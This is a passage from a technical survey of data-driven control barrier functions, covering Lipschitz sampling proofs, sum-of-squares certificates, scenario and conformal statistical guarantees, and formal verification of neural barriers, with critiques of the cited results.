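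The number of samples still grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method reduces computation for small problems but remains infeasible for large ones. The certificate also depends on the constant L_f, which Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating from the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among many sampled pairs of states. They acknowledge that this gives a lower bound on L_f, whereas the proof needs an upper bound. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the samples are too far apart and the certificate may be wrong.

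In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) build the error allowance into training. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with the sampled states as corners, and make h linear on each piece. The barrier condition must hold at every corner with a margin proportional to the size of the piece, so pieces can be large where the condition holds by a wide margin. The method uses recorded steps and needs no model of the dynamics, but it assumes a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics.

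As in Robey and colleagues' theorem, the margin restricts the method to sets whose boundary states all have some control that moves them strictly inside. In one example, the certified set was still nearly as large in area as the largest control-invariant set. The examples are all two-dimensional, and Strong and colleagues note that the standard way of constructing the triangles becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although newer algorithms have reached 17.

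### Systems that jump

When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its joint velocities change almost instantly. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) extends the validity theorem to hybrid systems, which have such jumps, by adding a fourth condition. At every state where a jump can occur, some allowed control must make h non-negative after the jump. The same margin argument applies to the jump samples, with their own margin, spacing and Lipschitz constant. This Lipschitz constant is at most L_h times that of the jump map, so it is easier to bound than the one for the derivative condition.

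Jumps weaken one part of the original proof because they can carry the system over the layer of negative samples. Training doesn't constrain h on the far side, so h could be positive there and satisfy the jump condition even if the state is unsafe. A designer should therefore also check that every jump lands in the region the data cover. Strong and colleagues handle the same problem in their step-by-step systems by treating every state outside their triangles as unsafe.

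Lindemann and colleagues tested the conditions on a bouncing ball whose speed must not exceed 2, controlled through artificial wind resistance and the damping of the floor. They trained a network on 5,000 safe states and 4,560 negative samples, with grid spacings of 0.02 and 0.01, and again used gradient lengths at the samples in place of true Lipschitz constants. The requirement for the negative layer held at every sample, the requirement for the safe samples held at 98.8%, and the requirement for the derivative and jump conditions held at 98.7%.

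These small shortfalls have different consequences. A safe sample that fails can be dropped, which shrinks the guaranteed region. A failure of the derivative or jump condition leaves a gap in the proof, because the system may pass through the neighborhood of that sample and have no suitable control there. About 60 of the 5,000 samples failed this way. In the simulated run, the ball stayed in the certified set throughout, but a single 2.25-second run tests few of those neighborhoods.

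Lindemann and colleagues' second example is a two-legged walker with a four-dimensional state. The demonstrations contain at most 375,000 states, from 500 runs of up to 750 steps, while a grid as fine as the planar one would need about 13 million. They report how often the walker's barrier met its training constraints, but they checked the theorem's conditions only for the ball.

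## Polynomial barriers from trajectory data by sum-of-squares programming

If the barrier and the dynamics are polynomials, sum-of-squares programming can use a single algebraic identity to prove a condition at every state in a region. Unlike the Lipschitz proofs, it needs no samples of the state space. It uses trajectory data to narrow down the unknown dynamics instead.

### Proving that a polynomial is never negative

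A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can't be negative anywhere. To look for such a form for p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, write p as zᵀQz, where z = (1, x, x²) and Q is a symmetric matrix. The entries of z are monomials, meaning products of powers of the variables, up to half the degree of p. Matching coefficients leaves one entry t of Q free, because x² arises both as 1·x² and as x·x:

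| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | t |
| **x** | 0 | −1 − 2t | 0 |
| **x²** | t | 0 | 1 |

If Q has no negative eigenvalues, factoring it gives a sum of squares. The condition holds for any t from −1 to −½. For example, t = −1 gives (x² − 1)² + x², and t = −½ gives (x² − ½)² + ¾. With t = 0 the matrix still represents p, but its middle entry is −1, so Q has a negative eigenvalue and factoring it does not give a sum of squares.

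Writing p as a sum of squares therefore means finding a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies linear equations. This is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. The coefficients of p can also be unknowns if they enter linearly, so a solver can search for a barrier and its proof at the same time.

Some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the sum-of-squares test can fail for them. The test is used anyway because deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative is computationally hard even at degree four, as Hall (2019) explains in *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials*.

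### Multipliers

Most barrier conditions have to hold only in part of the state space. The polynomial 2 + x − x² equals −4 at x = 3, so it is not a sum of squares. But it is non-negative for x between −1 and 1, and this identity proves it:

2 + x − x² = ½(x + 1)² + 1.5·(1 − x²).

The first term is a square, and 1 − x² is non-negative on the interval. The factor 1.5 is a multiplier. In general, a multiplier can be any sum-of-squares polynomial, and the solver chooses its coefficients. If an equation rather than an inequality defines the region, the multiplier can be any polynomial.

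For the braking car, the identity d = v²/10 + 1·h proves that the certified set contains no collisions. Wherever h ≥ 0, both terms on the right are non-negative, so d is too.

If a polynomial is strictly positive on a bounded region, suitable multipliers exist under a mild technical condition, but their degree may be very high. In practice the designer limits the degree, so a failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe, as Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*. Hall gives a related example, a stability proof for a jet engine model, in which the solver found no useful quadratic certificate but found one of degree four.

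### Which models fit the data

So far the dynamics were known. Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, assume only that they have the form

ẋ = A Z(x) + B W(x)u,

where the designer picks the monomials in Z and W, and the coefficient matrices A and B are unknown. An experiment records the state, the control and the rate of change ẋ at T moments. Luppi and colleagues collect these in three matrices with one column per moment: Z₀ holds the values of Z(x), V₀ the values of W(x)u, and X₁ the measured ẋ. Noise disturbs every measurement, but its size never exceeds a known bound. A pair (A, B) is consistent with the data if every column of X₁ − AZ₀ − BV₀ is no longer than that bound.

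Suppose the car's deceleration is b times the pedal position, which runs from 0 to 1, and the sensor noise is at most 0.5 m/s². A gentle driver holds the pedal at 0.6, and the sensor reads 3.0 m/s². The true deceleration is then between 2.5 and 3.5 m/s², so b is between 4.17 and 5.83. If a second reading at the same pedal position is 3.2 m/s², b must be at least 4.5. The barrier d − v²/9 is valid for every remaining b and requires a distance d of at least 11.1 meters at a speed v of 10 m/s.

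With data from a driver who brakes at 3 m/s², the methods that rely on the expert's own control could justify only the barrier d − v²/6, which corresponds to a stopping distance of 16.7 meters. Here the assumed form of the dynamics allows extrapolation from gentle braking to full braking. But if the tires start to skid at a pedal position of 0.8, the extrapolation is wrong, and the gentle driver's data would not show the error.

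The data must also be varied enough. If drag slows the car as well, the deceleration is cv + b·pedal, where c and b are both unknown. If the driver always presses the pedal in proportion to speed, say pedal = kv, the data determine only the sum c + bk. In general, Z₀ stacked on top of V₀ must have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A designer can check this directly and collect more data if it fails.

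This rank condition can be hard to satisfy with expert demonstrations. If W is constant and the expert follows a fixed feedback law built from the monomials in Z, the rows of V₀ are combinations of the rows of Z₀, and the condition fails however long the recording is. Luppi and colleagues instead run an experiment that deliberately excites the system.

### One barrier for every consistent model

Each of the T measurements rules out some models, so the set of consistent models has a complicated shape. Luppi and colleagues enclose it in an ellipsoid, which they make as small as they can by convex optimization. The rank condition guarantees that this optimization has a solution.

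They then look for a polynomial barrier h and a polynomial controller K that work for every model in the ellipsoid. Let F(x) be the rate of change that the central model predicts under K, and let r(x) be the largest error in that prediction over the ellipsoid. The error can make h fall faster than predicted by at most r(x)‖∇h(x)‖, so it is enough that, at every x,

∇h(x)·F(x) + ℓ(x)h(x) ≥ ε + r(x)‖∇h(x)‖.

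The constant ε is a small positive margin. The polynomial ℓ replaces the rate γ in the derivative condition and can have either sign, because it has no effect on the boundary, where h = 0. The last term contains square roots, so Luppi and colleagues replace it with a slightly larger expression that leads to a sum-of-squares condition on a matrix of polynomials.

Two further conditions use multipliers. The first keeps the certified set within the safety limits, as d = v²/10 + h does for the car. The second requires the set to contain an ellipsoid, which the program makes as large as possible.

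The program is not convex, because h multiplies ℓ and the gradient of h multiplies K. Luppi and colleagues therefore alternate between fixing h to solve for the controller and multipliers, and fixing those to improve h. The procedure needs a starting guess, which they get from a second, smaller experiment near the desired operating point.

The example is a platoon of two cars, with both speeds and the gap between the cars as the state. The gap must be at least 5 meters plus 0.2 seconds of travel at the rear car's speed, and at most 10 meters. From 1,000 simulated measurements with noise of at most 0.001, the method found a barrier of degree four. The set this barrier certified was about as large as one computed with perfect knowledge of the model.

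The published controller is unrealistic, though. It commands accelerations of about 33 m/s² for the front car and 63 m/s² for the rear one when both are at the intended cruising speed of 8.5 m/s and 8 meters apart. Luppi and colleagues show how to limit the control, which would presumably shrink the certified set.

The monomials in the example are also slightly wrong because they include no constant term. The simulated cars have a constant friction of 0.005 m/s², which is larger than the noise bound, so the true system doesn't strictly satisfy the assumptions of the proof. The error is negligible for a car, but it shows how easily a designer can violate these assumptions.

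### Synthesis from a single trajectory

Samari, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis*, avoid the set of models by assuming noise-free data. They work in discrete time, where the next state is x⁺ = A M(x) + Bu and M(x) is a vector of monomials. Using discrete time removes the need to measure rates of change, which most sensors don't provide.

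Three matrices hold the recorded monomials M₋, controls U₋ and next states X₊. At a new state x, choose weights w so that the weighted sum of the recorded monomial vectors equals the current one, M₋w = M(x). Then apply the same weighted sum of the recorded controls, u = U₋w. Because the dynamics are linear in M(x) and u, the next state is the same weighted sum of the recorded next states:

x⁺ = A M₋w + B U₋w = X₊w.

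The unknown matrices A and B no longer appear. Suitable weights exist at every x if M₋ has full row rank, which requires at least as many samples as monomials.

With exactly that many samples, only one choice of weights is possible, so the data determine the controller. More samples help only if the recorded controls did not all follow one law u = K M(x). If they did, then U₋w = K M₋w = K M(x), which is the same law, so this method can certify the logged controller but can't improve on it.

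The barrier has the form h(x) = c − xᵀPx, so the certified set is an ellipsoid. Samari and colleagues require that h never decrease from one step to the next, which is stricter than the usual condition. This stricter condition allows a change of variables that makes the search for P and the controller convex, so there is no need to alternate between them. Finally, they search for a level c that separates the starting region from the unsafe set.

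Tests of the method used a two-state jet engine with nine monomials and the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-state system, with six monomials. Fifteen samples were enough for each. None of the 100 simulated jet-engine runs or the 250 Lorenz runs entered the unsafe set.

The program puts no limit on the control, and in the published jet engine example the controller applies u ≈ 2,170 at the corner of the starting region where both states equal 2. The proof also has a gap, because the program enforces the barrier condition only where both states are between −10 and 10, but the certified ellipse extends to about ±35 in the second state. Samari and colleagues treat the square as the entire state space, which assumes that the system can't leave it. The Lorenz example has the same gap.

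Ashoori, Aminzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Control of Polynomial Systems via Physics-Guided Quadratic Constraints*, allow bounded noise, both in the data and while the controller is running. They can also use an approximate physical model with a known bound on its error, which rules out further models. Their table of results shows how many samples each version needed for a guarantee over unlimited time:

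| System (three states each) | Coefficients per equation | Samples, data only | Samples, with physical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 10 | 13 | 2 |
| Rotating spacecraft | 12 | 31 | 15 |
| Spacecraft with cubic terms | 22 | 35 | 13 |

Without noise, about as many samples as coefficients would identify each system. Noise raises that number, especially for the spacecraft, which had the largest noise bound. Two samples can't determine ten coefficients, so the Lorenz guarantee in the last column depends mostly on the physical model.

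Related methods handle time delays (*A Data-Driven Krasovskii-Based Approach for Safety Controller Design*, 2026) and random noise, for which the guarantee is probabilistic (*Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, 2025).

### What the proof needs in place of dense samples

The trajectories here have between 2 and 1,000 samples, far fewer than a Lipschitz proof would typically need. They are still enough for a proof that covers a continuous region because the methods make different assumptions.

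The most demanding assumption is that the dynamics are polynomial and that the designer's list includes every monomial that matters. A long list is safer but reduces precision, because noise makes each extra coefficient uncertain. Ahmadi, Israel and Topcu (2018), in *Controller Synthesis for Safety of Physically-Viable Data-Driven Models*, do not assume polynomial dynamics. They fit smooth curves to one trajectory and use a known limit on quantities such as acceleration to bound what can happen next. But the error can grow after the data end, and their guarantee covers only a finite time.

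The safety proof also depends on the noise bound. If the bound is too small, the set of consistent models may exclude the true one, and the proof then does not cover the real system. A bound that is too large may let in models that no controller can keep safe. Ashoori and colleagues point out that the program can then become infeasible, because the same barrier and controller must work for every model in the set.

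These methods require the user to specify the unsafe set with polynomial inequalities. They learn how the machine moves but not which states are unsafe, so they don't replace methods that infer constraints from experts. The two could be combined, but any error in the inferred unsafe set would carry over into the proof.

### How fast the program grows

For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, Q has one row for each monomial of degree at most k, so it has (n + k)!/(n! k!) rows. Here 2k is the degree of the whole barrier condition. If the barrier has degree six and the dynamics are cubic, for example, ∇h·f has degree eight.

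| States | Degree | Rows of Q | Distinct entries of Q | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 28 | 406 | 210 |
| 6 | 8 | 210 | 22,155 | 3,003 |
| 12 | 8 | 1,820 | 1,657,110 | 125,970 |

At a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial in the number of states, which is much slower than a grid's growth but still a serious limit. A standard solver builds a second matrix with one row and one column per equation. If that matrix is dense, it takes about 127 gigabytes in the last case, compared with 72 megabytes for six states at the same degree.

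More samples can also make the program larger. Ashoori and colleagues use a separate polynomial multiplier for every sample, which is practical for 35 samples but would take a lot of computation for 1,000. Luppi and colleagues summarize all the samples in an ellipsoid described by matrices of fixed size, but the ellipsoid includes some models that the data rule out.

### Robots whose dynamics are not polynomial

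Most robots rotate, and their equations contain sines and cosines. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, remove these by adding variables. They replace the heading θ with c = cos θ and s = sin θ. If ω is the turning rate, the chain rule gives

ċ = −sω and ṡ = cω,

which are polynomials. A vehicle's forward motion v cos θ becomes vc. The equation c² + s² = 1 keeps the new variables consistent and enters the program with an unrestricted multiplier. This step, called polynomial lifting, involves no approximation.

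The alternative is to divide the range of headings into sectors, approximate the sine and cosine by straight lines in each, and prove the barrier condition for every possible approximation error. This takes 64 invariance conditions with 16 sectors, while lifting takes one. Sectors also create an artificial edge between θ = π and θ = −π, which are the same heading. Without an added constraint, the barrier for one vehicle had opposite signs on the two sides of this edge for 39% of the states tested.

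Chaubey and colleagues compared the two representations on a vehicle with controlled acceleration and turning, and on a multirotor flying in a vertical plane. Both had to get past a round obstacle. The coverage column gives the share of randomly drawn states that the barrier certified.

| System | Representation | Coverage | Synthesis time | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 16 sectors | 51.1% | 32.8 min | 92 of 500 |
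| Vehicle | Lifted | 55.9% | 5.9 min | 500 of 500 |
| Multirotor | 16 sectors | 51.9% | 170.3 min | 366 of 443 |
| Multirotor | Lifted | 56.0% | 114.4 min | 386 of 443 |

No run with either representation hit the obstacle. The lifted barrier's main practical advantage was that it interfered less, most clearly for the vehicle. But the vehicle's median clearance from the obstacle was only about 1 millimeter, compared with 31 centimeters for the sector version. That is acceptable in a simulation with an exact model, but a real vehicle would need a larger margin.

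Chaubey and colleagues also tried lifting with a method that builds several barriers one after another, each for one fixed control. Fixing the control makes each search convex, as it does in Robey and colleagues' training problem. With 1,000 sampled states to guide the search, the method covered more than 99% of the test states for each system, using seven barriers for the vehicle and six for the multirotor. Solving took less than half a minute per system. These tests used an earlier benchmark's state ranges, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those in the table.

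Lifting adds a variable for each angle, which makes the program larger. The number of coefficients in a barrier of degree four rose from 126 to 210 for the vehicle and from 210 to 330 for the multirotor. For an arm with seven joints, lifting would increase the number of states from 14 to 21. Even if the lifted dynamics were polynomial, the matrix at degree eight would grow from 3,060 rows to 12,650.

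These experiments used known dynamics, and combining lifting with the single-trajectory methods is not straightforward. Those methods work in discrete time, and the simplest way of discretizing the lifted equations violates the constraint c² + s² = 1. After one step of length τ, c² + s² equals 1 + ω²τ², so the state no longer corresponds to any heading. Luppi and colleagues' continuous-time method avoids this problem but requires measurements of the rates of change.

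## Statistical guarantees from random samples

Lipschitz and sum-of-squares proofs cover every state in a region, but they need bounds on steepness or a known form for the dynamics. With a statistical guarantee, the barrier may still fail somewhere, but the probability that a random test finds a failure is bounded. In the simplest form of this guarantee, the number of tests required doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so it can be used on machines too complicated for either kind of proof.

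### Testing a finished barrier

Suppose an engineer has trained a barrier and will not change it again. The engineer draws 300 starting states at random from the certified set, runs the safety filter from each one in a simulator, and sees no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 runs without a violation would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So the violation rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

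The 1% is an upper bound on the chance that a new run fails, provided its starting state comes from the same distribution. The 95% is the confidence that the 300 random draws produced a correct bound. If many engineers tested barriers this way, at most one in 20 would get a false bound.

Bounding the rate by 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If k of N runs fail, the bound is the ε that solves

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summing over i from 0 to k,

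where 1 − β is the confidence and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to 1.6%, and three failures raise it to 2.6%.

The calculation is wrong if the 300 runs also helped to train the barrier. Training adjusts h until the violations at its samples disappear, so finding none there is weak evidence about other states. If training picks from 1,000 candidate barriers, each with a true violation rate of 1%, about 49 of them will pass all 300 tests by luck, and training will pick one of those. To have 95% confidence in the chosen barrier, we have to divide the 5% chance of error among all 1,000 candidates, which raises the bound to 3.2%. A neural network has practically unlimited candidates, so this correction doesn't help.

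*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the formula to decide how much of a learned safe set to keep. A network estimates how far a system can stay from collision over a fixed time, and raising the threshold on this estimate above zero discards doubtful states. In a nine-dimensional problem with three cars, a threshold that excluded every failed sample gave a safety level of 99.999%. Allowing some failed samples lowered the safety level to 99.974% but increased the certified volume by 45%.

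Choosing a threshold after seeing the results is also a form of fitting, but Lin and Bansal set β so low (10⁻¹⁶) that even if they had compared 1,000 thresholds fixed in advance, the chance that any bound was false would be at most 10⁻¹³.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach gets a bound from the training samples by counting how many of them determine the solution. Suppose a convex program chooses d numbers, such as the weights of fixed features, subject to one constraint per random sample. At most d samples determine the solution. Deleting any of the others would not change it, so they serve almost as well as held-out tests. Under mild conditions, the bound is the one above with k = d − 1, so fitting d numbers raises it as much as d − 1 failures in a held-out test would. With 13 numbers and 300 samples, the bound is 6.4%, compared with 1% for 300 held-out samples and no failures.

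Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, apply this to systems with random noise, where neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution is known. They draw states independently from the whole state space, start the system many times from each one, and record the next states. They then fit a polynomial h that

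- is at least λ − 1 at the starting states,
- is at most zero at the unsafe states,
- never exceeds λ, and
- falls by at most c per step on average.

The shortfall λ − h is at most 1 at the start and grows by at most c per step on average. It is at least λ in any unsafe state, so the chance of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is at most (1 + cH)/λ.

In one example, three connected rooms start at 17 to 18 °C and must stay below 29 °C for three five-minute steps. Salamati and colleagues sampled 6 million random states with 400 noisy next states each, or 2.4 billion transitions. The scenario bound limits the share of states that violate the conditions to about 4 in a million. A region that small can't contain a ball with a radius above 0.26 °C. With an estimated Lipschitz constant of 1.5, the conditions can change by at most 0.39 over that distance. They held at the samples with a margin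 of 0.46, so they hold at every state.

The result is a safety probability of at least 80%, with 99% confidence. The probability is over the noise, and the confidence is over the random draw of the data. The bound is very loose, because the true probability is practically 100%. The rooms have no heating and it is 10 °C outside, so they can't warm up to 29 °C in 15 minutes. Even with a known model, the certificate only guaranteed 87.5%.

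The Lipschitz step also makes the number of samples grow exponentially with the number of state variables again. When Salamati and colleagues designed a heating controller for a single room, the method needed 1.5 million pairs of state and control with 833,330 noise draws each, or 1.25 trillion transitions, to guarantee a safety probability of at least 80% over five hours with 95% confidence. They could not reach a target of 90% even with 3 million pairs.

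They also simulated 10,000 runs of this controller, and all stayed safe. If the starting temperatures were random, those runs alone would bound the violation rate by 0.03%. The certificate has the advantage of covering every starting temperature in the range, but its data must come from restarting the system at randomly chosen states, which an ordinary log can't provide.

### Trajectories as samples

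In *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) treat a whole trajectory as one sample. The dynamics are deterministic and have no control input to choose, so only the starting state is random. The certificate is a neural network whose value may fall along a trajectory, but not fast enough to reach the unsafe level before a fixed end time.

Training a network is not a convex problem, so the number of weights no longer limits how many samples determine the solution. Rickard and colleagues instead count the trajectories in a compression set, a subset from which the same algorithm would have produced the same network. Their algorithm, adapted from the discrete-time method in *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025), builds this set during training. It normally updates the network using the worst trajectory already in the set. It adds a trajectory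 from outside the set only if its loss is at least as high and its gradient conflicts with the current direction. The fewer trajectories it adds, the lower the bound.

For a two-dimensional jet engine model, 1,000 trajectories gave an upper bound of about 1.5%, with 99% confidence, on the chance that a trajectory from a new random starting state violates the certificate's conditions. Splitting the data might have done as well. If a network trained on 500 trajectories had no violations on the other 500, the bound would be 0.9%. But the compression method can use all the data for training.

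An earlier method that samples pairs of successive states needed 257,149 pairs and 14 times as much computing time for the same example, but its guarantee covers all trajectories with 99% confidence. For a four-dimensional system, Rickard and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples and still provide practically no confidence. Their own method gave a risk of 21% with 99.999% confidence from 100 trajectories.

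Sensors record a trajectory only at intervals, and the conditions could fail in between. Rickard and colleagues account for this by adding a margin proportional to the longest interval. This again requires Lipschitz constants, which they estimate, but a designer can shrink the margin by recording more often instead of covering the state space more densely.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) makes the problem convex again for neural networks. It first trains the certificate and controller by any method, then adjusts only some of the parameters by solving a linear program over random states. This scales to larger systems than the paper's other method, which partitions the state space, but it can't rule out a small set of states where the certificate fails. The random states must not have been used in the first stage, because the scenario bound doesn't account for fitting done there.

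### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out samples into a correction for a trained model. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control. The method gives each sample a score that is higher when the model does worse. With 999 held-out samples, the score of a new sample from the same distribution is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds the 990th smallest held-out score with a probability of at most 1%.

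That 1% is an average over all the held-out sets that might have been drawn. For the set actually drawn, the bound is 1.6% at 95% confidence, the same as for nine failures in 999 tests. Lin and Bansal prove that, in general, this form of conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach.

In *CP-NCBF*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) use such scores to set the training margin of a neural barrier for a system with known dynamics. They draw states at random from the whole state space and score each by its worst violation of the three barrier conditions. Like MS and colleagues, they first train with no margin, then retrain with a quantile q of the scores as the margin, and repeat until q is no longer positive.

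Each round needs new random states, because the previous ones have influenced training. Repeating the test until the barrier passes also gives it several chances to pass by luck, so a careful designer would divide β among the rounds.

Keeping h and certifying only the states where h ≥ q may not give a control-invariant set. On the new boundary, where h = q, h must not decrease, but the original training only ensured ḣ ≥ −α(q) there. Lin and Bansal can raise the threshold because they test each set with complete runs.

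Tayal and colleagues tested the method on a ground vehicle with three state variables, an aerial vehicle with six, and a four-legged robot with eight that had to avoid a moving obstacle. They trained on 20,000 to 50,000 points. A comparison method based on Lipschitz constants needed 54 million points for the ground vehicle and was infeasible for the other two systems. For the ground vehicle, the conformal barrier at a level of 99.9% certified a larger set than the Lipschitz method.

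### A small share of states can affect most runs

The 99.9% in *CP-NCBF* refers to random states, so it doesn't mean that 99.9% of runs are safe. If the states along a run were independent random draws, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 63% chance of including at least one violation. For real runs, the chance can be higher or lower, depending on where the violations are.

For the braking car, consider all distances up to 50 meters and speeds up to 20 m/s. Suppose the learned barrier is correct except in a strip 5 centimeters wide just inside the boundary d = v²/10. The strip makes up only 0.1% of the states. But whenever a driver keeps accelerating toward the wall, the filter intervenes and lets h decrease toward zero, so the car ends up in the strip. More generally, a safety filter matters most near the boundary, where few random samples fall.

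Sampling complete runs avoids this problem, because a run counts as a failure if anything goes wrong during it. The probability refers to runs of the tested length from the tested starting distribution, so a bound for one-minute runs gives little information about an hour of operation.

### Why a log contains fewer samples than it seems to

All these bounds assume that the samples are independent or, for conformal prediction, at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Consecutive states in a log are neither independent nor exchangeable. If a car is 20 meters from the wall and driving toward it at 10 m/s, 0.01 seconds later it is about 19.9 meters away at nearly the same speed, so checking the second state adds almost no information.

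Treating states from the same demonstration as independent can greatly understate the possible violation rate. If 30 demonstrations provide 100 states each and none of the 3,000 states violates the conditions, this treatment gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of states in violation, at 95% confidence. But only the 30 runs are independent, and observing no violations in them gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of runs with a violation, at the same confidence. Even this bound assumes that the starting conditions and drivers are a random sample of those the filter will encounter.

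MS and colleagues compute conformal margins from expert demonstrations, and these margins have the same problem if the held-out states come from the same runs as the training states. Holding out whole runs prevents this leak. Taking one random state from each held-out run also makes the samples independent, but leaves very few of them.

### When the filter changes the distribution

Even independent runs don't support a statistical guarantee for a new filter if they were recorded under a different controller. The new filter can take the machine to states that are not in the log, and the log can't be used to estimate how often the barrier conditions fail there.

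The direct solution is to test the filter that the machine will use. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) starts the complete switching controller from independent random states and counts the runs that enter the failure set. This gives the same bound as the formula for a finished barrier. The test requires a faithful simulator or new runs on the real machine, so a fixed log isn't enough. Any later change to the controller or its starting conditions requires a new test.

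*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) tries to extend a guarantee from one controller to the next. It bounds the worst-case change an update can make to the distribution and uses a form of conformal prediction that allows for a change of that size. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the bound is.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) instead corrects the filter while it is running. A network predicts the safety value that would follow from the nominal command, and a learned safe policy takes over if the prediction is below a threshold. This check does not use a derivative condition. After each step, the filter uses the next observation to compute an updated value and see whether the prediction was too high. It then raises the threshold by a quantile of the past overestimates.

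The quantile also adapts. At step t the filter uses the (1 − αₜ)-quantile, then sets

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ is a learning rate, and errₜ is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the quantile and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. One error therefore balances four steps without errors. If αₜ gets too close to zero, the quantile becomes infinite, so the safe policy takes over and no error is possible.

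Because αₜ can't drift far in either direction, the error rate approaches α in the long run. Over T steps, it differs from α by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λT). If αₜ starts at 0.2, this is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 after 100. The proof doesn't assume independence or a particular distribution, so it still holds when the filter changes which states the machine visits.

The method does not bound the risk at a particular moment or in a particular run. The errors could all come in the last seconds before a crash, and the average would still be correct. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* similarly objects that adaptive methods generally fail to provide probabilistic guarantees for control. The errors are also measured against the network's own later estimates of safety, so if the network consistently mistakes a dangerous state for a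 safe one, the filter detects no error. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft guarantee and don't certify that the safe policy is safe.

They tested the filter on a simulated car that navigates from images. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Steps with a negative learned safety value | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
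| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

The adaptive filter with α = 0.2 had about a quarter as many negative steps as the fixed threshold. It also used the safe policy slightly less and reached about as many goals. Both filters made the car far less useful than it was with no filter. The first column counts steps that the network itself rated unsafe, so the results don't show how many collisions the adaptive threshold prevented.

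## Formal verification of a trained neural barrier

A formal verifier can prove that a trained barrier fails nowhere in a chosen region, or find a state where it does, whereas statistical tests can show that it rarely fails. The proof depends only on the finished network and the dynamics, so it holds even if the demonstrations or labels were poor.

A verifier has to establish two claims:

- h(x) < 0 at every state in the failure set, so the barrier certifies no failures.
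- Wherever h is near zero, some allowed control meets the derivative condition, so the machine can't be forced across the boundary.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check the second claim at every state with h ≥ 0, not just near the boundary. This is stricter, but it ensures that a safety filter with the chosen α has a solution throughout the certified set. In both versions, the verifier can use the best allowed control, even if no expert demonstrated it.

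### Counterexamples from a solver

In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) alternate between training and checking a neural barrier for systems whose controller is already fixed. They train a small network on 500 or 1,000 random states. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a logical formula, then searches the whole state space for a violation, which is a starting state with h < 0, an unsafe state with h ≥ 0, or a state where h = 0 and h is falling. If the solver finds one, they scatter random points around it, move those points in the direction that makes the violation worse, and add them to the training data. The loop ends when the solver proves that no violation exists, which may never happen.

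One of the solvers, dReal, can handle sines and exponentials but works to a numerical tolerance, so it sometimes reports a violation that isn't real. A false violation only adds a harmless training sample. When dReal reports no violation, the result is reliable.

In a three-dimensional obstacle problem, the method started from 500 samples and trained in 20 seconds. An earlier method without the loop used 2.1 million samples and trained for 53 minutes. But checking time rises quickly with dimension. The solver took 0.2 seconds for a system with four state variables and 75 seconds for one with eight, even though both certificates were linear functions of the state.

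Peruffo and colleagues also used a solver to check five polynomial certificates produced by sum-of-squares software. The solver confirmed one, refuted one, and timed out on the other three. Sum-of-squares software uses rounded arithmetic, so its output also needs an exact check before it counts as a proof.

### Linear bounds on the network and its gradient

Solvers become slow on larger networks because they work with the exact formula. Linear bound propagation replaces the formula with simpler bounds that hold throughout a small region, and splits the region if the bounds are too loose.

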